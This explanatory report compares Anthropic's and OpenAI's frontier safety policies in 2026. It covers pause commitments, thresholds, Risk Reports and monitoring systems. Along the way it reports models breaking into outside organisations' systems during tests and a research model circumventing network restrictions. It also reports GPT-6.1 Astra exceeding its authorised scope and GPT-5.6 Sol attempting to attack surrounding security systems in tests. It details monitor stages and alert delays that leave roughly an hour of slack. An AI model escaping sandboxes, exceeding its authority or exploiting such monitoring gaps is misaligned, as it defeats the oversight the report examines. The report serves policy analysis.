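Anthropic also stopped listing the controls for future ASLs, an approach it now considers "overly rigid". It now uses the term mainly for protections already in place. In return for this flexibility, the policy introduces two kinds of document, Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

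### How the pledge to pause changed

Until February 2026, the pledge did not depend on other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic now commits itself to delaying development and deployment in only two situations:

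- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

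In a third situation, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all a few months from a highly capable model, and one competitor has excellent protections while the other has poor ones. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead. The second doesn't apply because it requires strong evidence that every competitor has good protections. Anthropic could then proceed with weaker protections than the careful company has. A single secretive competitor would also release Anthropic from the second commitment, since nobody would have strong evidence about its protections.

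The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further, because it refers only to the threshold for automated research. For biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it doesn't commit to waiting if those prove too weak for a more dangerous model.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy is looser than that, because Anthropic can also be released from the first commitment if a competitor is about to develop such a model. Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. Microsoft's promise to pause has no exception for competitors.

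### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic's main reason resembles Google's argument about collective action. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported this.

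The thresholds were also a problem. According to TuttoTech, biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, so they gave Anthropic little evidence to persuade governments or competitors to act. Meanwhile, the American government had begun to prioritise competitiveness, and a strict federal law looked unlikely.

The most developed objection, made by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that people relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

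Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, so readers had no guarantee that the commitments would last. But that warning weakens the case for the rewrite, because Anthropic already had a way out if a reckless competitor caught up. Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The collective-action argument supports waiving a delay in an emergency, but Anthropic used it to justify a policy under which it would delay only in exceptional cases.

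The argument is also much stronger against a two-year pause than against a two-month one. Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier if it paused for long, while a short pause might cost it some revenue. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by at least six weeks without any promise from its competitors to do the same.

### Risk Reports and the people who approve them

A Risk Report sets out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these internal models include any that do large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must publish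 a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses these greater risks. Covering internal models is an advance on system cards, which normally appear only when customers get a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument on misalignment as a safety case. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". It then argues that its monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some of these claims were wrong. Each claim has separate evidence, so a critic can accept one and dispute another.

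Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of the claims at once. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is weak evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's risk-report methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

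Anthropic's experts draft each report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Naming these two roles is more specific than Google's "appropriate governance function", but the chief executive is also responsible for revenue.

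If a marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a risk is high in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Google and Microsoft have marginal-risk clauses but no equivalent step. The weak point is the word "major", because the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, and therefore deciding what counts as major.

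At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures.

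### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it failed to reach them.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal way of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Staff built an automated system and compared it with the bounties Anthropic had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early.

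Outsiders can check the deadline and understand the comparison, so this goal is far more useful than a promise to improve testing. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Missing the goal would have embarrassed the company but would not have prevented it from developing or releasing a model.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Main changes |
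|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and refined the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports |
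| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the threshold for automated research again, limited the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports to 200 employees, let a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, required Anthropic to disclose redactions, and let several reviewers share one report |

Version 3.2 did the most to strengthen independent oversight, because it lets the trust order a review that management doesn't want. Version 3.4 weakens oversight by limiting access to unredacted reports. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the full text, but most now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some facts are too sensitive to circulate in a growing company.

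The repeated changes to the research threshold matter most, because that threshold determines when Anthropic might have to delay. In version 3.0, "doubling the rate of progress" could have meant doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in the models' overall capabilities. In its example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing and a factor of 3 from better algorithms each year, or 9 in total. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so gaining a factor of 81 in one year would double the pace.

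Version 3.4 addresses a less obvious case, in which a tighter chip supply would slow progress without AI help to a factor of 3 a year, but AI help brings it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the pace compared with no AI help, yet models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that AI could be doing half the work of building AI without triggering the rule. To measure either version, staff have to estimate what progress would have been without AI tools.

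### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic's first publicly known pauses of 2026 resulted from security failures, not from crossing a threshold. Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. According to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that misconfiguration explained the break-ins better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back.

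Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In these simulated settings, a model learns by trial and error, for example by trying to break into a practice network. If a setting is not properly isolated, the model can try to break into real computers.

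Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built a system that watches a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test, and alerts a person. The company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require these pauses. Its commitments to delay apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic had not said that it had one. The policy left the company free to pause, as version 3.1 made explicit. The clearest interruption to training that year came from an incident that none of the policy's thresholds cover.

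### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, was also voluntary. Amodei announced it in September 2026 and says the evaluators have since begun work. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

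This commitment goes well beyond the outside review in the policy. A reviewer under the policy receives a finished Risk Report, has 30 days to comment, and gets answers to some follow-up questions. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem that Anthropic left out of the report or never saw. But because the commitment isn't in the policy, Anthropic could end the arrangement without the board approval needed to amend the policy.

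METR's findings, published in November, are directly relevant to the research threshold. Reuters reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This appears to compare progress with and without that help, and version 3.4 treats such a comparison as insufficient by itself.

### The research threshold and the delayed training run

Anthropic nevertheless decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. In an earlier filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had done so, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this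 assessment is uncertain".

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so the company can cross the threshold before any single model does. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the danger is acceleration, because a company that waits for proof may have little time to respond.

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times described the decision as activating part of the policy. The decision calls for the measures in the last row of the table of thresholds, such as the security projects and the comprehensive logs. It is less clear whether an outside review is also compulsory, because that rule applies to a Risk Report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 had.

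The decision also did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. To count as being in the lead, Anthropic must expect to have a highly capable model imminently and have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei himself says leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety and security were still unsatisfactory. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also moving over 100 more employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Reuters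 reported that the company had delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

In practice, this is close to the old pledge. Anthropic raised the standard its safeguards had to meet, found that it needed more time, and held up training until they improved. Unlike with the old pledge, however, it has not published the standard, so nobody outside the company can tell in January whether the safeguards met it or Anthropic decided not to wait any longer.

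Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, so that it can't immediately speed up work on the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, which also proposes federal legislation. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

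## OpenAI: the Preparedness Framework and the Astra decisions

OpenAI's framework required the company to act in the summer of 2026, when tests suggested that a model called Astra had reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, did not require any of the pauses Anthropic made that year. OpenAI explained many of its decisions publicly as it made them, so readers can compare them with the written rule in unusual detail.

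### From the mission to a framework

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". In its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, the company promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promises that if another safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it.

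OpenAI's mission alone would not help an engineer decide whether a model is safe to release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrows it to preventing "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 300 people would fall below that threshold, although OpenAI's other safety rules would still apply. The threshold is high, but Google does not give a figure.

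The framework does not include the Charter's promise to stop competing. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in response to a competitor's dangerous model.

### The beta version and an early objection

OpenAI called the December 2023 beta version a "living document" and presented it as part of a wider approach to safety. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's summary in a forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, staff were to test for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. They would fine-tune the model to bring out those abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi liked that OpenAI had set separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

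Stein-Perlman approved of the basic if-then design. But he withdrew most of his praise because he thought the thresholds might be high enough to be "a fatal flaw", and he hoped OpenAI would lower them in the final version. His concern was reasonable, because even a strict rule has no effect until a model reaches the threshold that triggers it.

Version 2, the latest version found, followed in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the changes. The company cut the number of capability levels from four to two, High and Critical, because the lower two had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. That method was flawed because a model that refuses every test question may still answer when an attacker rephrases the questions.

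OpenAI also dropped the fixed testing interval. Staff now test any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. The new rule applies even to changes that need no extra training, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, but the decision to test now depends on a judgement about what is plausible rather than a number that anyone at the company could check.

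### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** staff can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** staff can build or find tests that follow the danger closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
- **Net new:** the attacker could not have caused this harm, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
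- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three categories met all five criteria in version 2.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
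| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

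The criteria exclude some risks that other companies include. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through product rules, such as a ban on using its tools for political campaigning. It argues that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. Slow changes in what people believe would also be unlikely to meet the last criterion. Google's and Microsoft's frameworks both cover manipulation.

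OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up or a superhuman scientist. If AI tools tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic would probably cross its threshold while OpenAI remained at High.

OpenAI also has "research categories" for capabilities that it can't yet measure well enough or that do harm mainly by weakening other protections. The five are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. These have no High or Critical levels, but some still affect what OpenAI has to do. For example, if a model reaches High in a tracked category and has also shown the ability to undermine safeguards, OpenAI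 has to show that its safeguards hold up against that ability.

### What High and Critical require

A model rated High needs strong security during development. If the rating is in the biological or cyber category, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment, because it might be able to break out of the systems that monitor it. A High rating for self-improvement requires only the security.

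For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard. This is stricter than Google's framework, which lets staff continue training a model without deployment safeguards if its security is adequate. But OpenAI left the Critical standard for later. The framework's appendix describes safeguards only for High models, and the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

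Suppose OpenAI has a new model and an automated set of hacking tasks. Staff have decided in advance that a score of 60% would suggest the model is High. They run a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and it scores 64%. The process then goes as follows:

1. Staff put the result and any doubts about it into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a trial with expert hackers.
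3. If the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways it could lead to severe harm, the protection against each one, and the residual risk.
4. The group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since attackers will later find better tools and techniques. The Preparedness Framework uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" without specifying how low the residual risk must be. Staff choose a measure of success for each safeguard.

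OpenAI can also choose among several kinds of argument. To address the risk from malicious users, it may argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk from a misaligned model, it may argue that the model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions, operates under reliable oversight, or lacks the access it would need to cause harm. One convincing argument can be enough for each route to harm, so a company could release a model whose values it doubts if it trusts its monitoring.

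### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses) makes the decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

This is clearer than Google's "appropriate governance function", but it gives one person a lot of power. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms. Leadership can also reject the group's advice or decide without it, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". An adviser who regularly opposed launches could lose the seat after a year. The chief executive can overrule everyone in this arrangement except the board, which may not learn of a disagreement until after a launch. Employees have some influence because they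 can report violations and request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Version 2 of the framework assigns its main duties to the advisory group, leadership and the board, so reorganising the testing team would not by itself break a rule, but it could weaken the evidence they receive.

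### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause applies if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then relax its own safeguards for that type of capability, but only if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly announces the change, and stays more protective than the other company.

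These conditions are better than Google's, which don't require Google to announce anything. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a competitor still allows a large drop in its own safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and a careless competitor's stop 40%, OpenAI could go down to 41% and still meet that condition. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

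The advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. A competitor's release could therefore make the group more lenient without OpenAI formally relaxing a requirement, in which case the duty to announce the change might not apply.

### Astra and the written rule

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved.

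OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at that point, so the agents caused the incident with abilities below the level that triggers the framework's heaviest restrictions on development. This supports Stein-Perlman's earlier objection to the thresholds. The incident also had more to do with autonomy and respect for safeguards, which OpenAI still treated as research categories, than with misuse by malicious customers.

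Astra's test results arrived a few weeks later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

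OpenAI made this decision because of its written framework. Without a Critical level, the company would probably not have made a public announcement and ordered a partial halt over a model that nobody outside the company had used. As Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted on a danger it couldn't rule out, without waiting for proof.

It is less clear that OpenAI did everything the rule demanded. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards for Critical. OpenAI announced stricter controls at the same time as the finding, and it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so the rule could be read as allowing work that met the new controls to continue. But OpenAI was still putting those controls in place and had not updated the framework as it had expected to. Its blog post listed measures but did not set a standard that a colleague could check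 a model against. A strict reading would have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until that standard existed, but OpenAI decided for itself how much of the work had to stop.

### The August pause and the promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

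OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It later described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The framework has no rule that a security incident must stop training, so the pause was mainly a judgement by the company. The pause led to new rules, including stronger isolation for any task that runs model-written code and tighter limits on internet access.

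Monitoring changed the most. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments and its most important training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. It works in stages:

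1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, stronger automated systems examine the model's actions and its available reasoning.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

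An agent that does something dangerous could therefore continue for about an hour without OpenAI missing these targets. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a large amount for a company short of computing power, so it is better evidence of commitment than a statement of principle.

OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The admission matters because version 2 concentrates on what a model can do and whether OpenAI should deploy it, while the July incident happened inside a test.

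### The Critical rating and the release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, made Astra the first model with a Critical rating. OpenAI had released its first model rated High for cybersecurity only in February.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and combined them into working attacks.

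The Critical threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The published examples cover a browser, an operating system and a component used in browsers, which may not count as "many". OpenAI therefore seems to have interpreted the threshold cautiously, against its own commercial interest.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra because the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the framework, OpenAI can cite restricted access of this kind as one argument that it has guarded against misuse.

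Some of the evidence for the safeguards is easy to overestimate. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker with 20 of them would have this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

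In practice, attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and bans accounts. The calculation only shows why refusal can't be the main protection for a Critical model.

OpenAI also built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The post does not give the number of runs, and even zero attempts in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A model that recognised the test might also behave better in it than elsewhere, as with Gemini 4 Argon.

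OpenAI based both the rating and the requirement for safeguards on its written framework. Deciding whether those safeguards were good enough took judgement, because OpenAI had published no Critical standard to compare them with. The post doesn't mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement. It said that its new safety and security requirements for the run were in place. The rule for Critical models should work this way, holding back development until protections exist, but OpenAI wrote the requirements during the delay and then decided that it had met them.

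### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new protections failed within weeks, when a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported the pause in November, when OpenAI described the episode.

In August, OpenAI had written that it designed its controls so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised internet access. Either the controls did not work as designed or they did not cover this run. Both explanations raise doubts about how quickly OpenAI had moved its research to safer systems.

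Under the framework, OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds that they aren't working as expected, but it doesn't have to stop training every top model during the review. The 11-day stop was an ad hoc judgement, much stricter than the written rule. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for the common limits it proposed to the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

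Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the clearest case in which an OpenAI safety test prevented a release altogether, although the evidence comes from press reports, not a published assessment.

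The framework gave OpenAI grounds for the decision but did not require it. One way to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm is to show that it consistently follows instructions, which is harder to do for a model that exceeds its authority. OpenAI could have relied on monitoring and restricted permissions instead, which the framework also accepts. It apparently decided they weren't enough, perhaps because the agents in July and the research model in September had both gone beyond what OpenAI allowed.

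The decision stopped only one version in the series. By late November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described protections in a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are meant to stop people from extracting the model's hidden reasoning to train a copy, a different problem from the one reported in GPT-6.1.

### Safety cases for training runs

Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, although the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted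 against its developers' intentions.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a product, because training changes the model every day. The imaginary company's case for its monitored website covered a finished model, which staff could test before they opened the site. During a training run, staff might show on Monday that the model can't escape its test environment and find by Friday that it has learned how. The case would therefore have to include regular new tests and a rule for stopping the run, for example if the model tries to reach a forbidden server. It would also have to explain why the monitoring would still work on a model more capable than any the company had tested.

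This proposal would fill the largest gap in version 2, whose main documents support decisions about deployment. It was still a set of guidelines in September, but IT之家 reported that by November OpenAI was introducing the process and asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, even though this slowed its releases.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its models during training and internal use, work it described as "complementing our safety cases". METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI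 would notice if one did.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic, which embeds evaluators with access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the November agreements fall short of that promise. OpenAI gives assessors the internal material that each assessment needs, so they may have trouble investigating a problem that nobody anticipated.

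The terms on publication are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information in writing or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

OpenAI acted under outside pressure. It linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

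### GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers

On 5 November, OpenAI released a model built for the same ability that had led to Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a tool for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because of the danger of misuse.

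GPT-6 Cyber differs from Astra mostly in which tasks it refuses. In one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, even with the wider permissions that Daybreak Blue gives defenders, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and sent proposed fixes to its developer, Mozilla.

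Because the model refuses so little, OpenAI has to rely on choosing its customers well, monitoring them and keeping the model within the limits they set. In tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of cases without special instructions, and in all cases with them. The figure for its predecessor was 94.49%, so the failure rate fell from 5.51% to 0.07%. If real work resembled the tests, running the model 100,000 times without the instructions would still lead to about 70 attacks on systems that the customer had no permission to touch.

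The framework lists trusted access, identity checks and monitoring as ways to limit misuse, which explains why the release took this form. But OpenAI had written those examples for models at the High level, so it again had to judge for itself that they were sufficient at the Critical level. The benefit to defenders presumably influenced that judgement.

### The November rules and the missing rewrite

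On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for models in research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Preparedness Framework organises protections mainly by a model's capability, while the newer safeguards also depend on what the model can reach at each stage.

During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet and runs them in several layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds through a central "Control Room". This control is built into the computing infrastructure, so it works even if a research team forgot to give its experiment an off switch.

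The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. Under the August targets, up to 30 minutes could pass between a serious alert and that order, so the automatic stop is more valuable than the manual one, though it only helps with events that the monitoring detects.

Isolation matters less once OpenAI's employees start using a model. They may let it search the internet, read their Slack messages and change the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring for leaked data or attempts to bypass restrictions. After release, it also has to deal with misuse by large numbers of customers.

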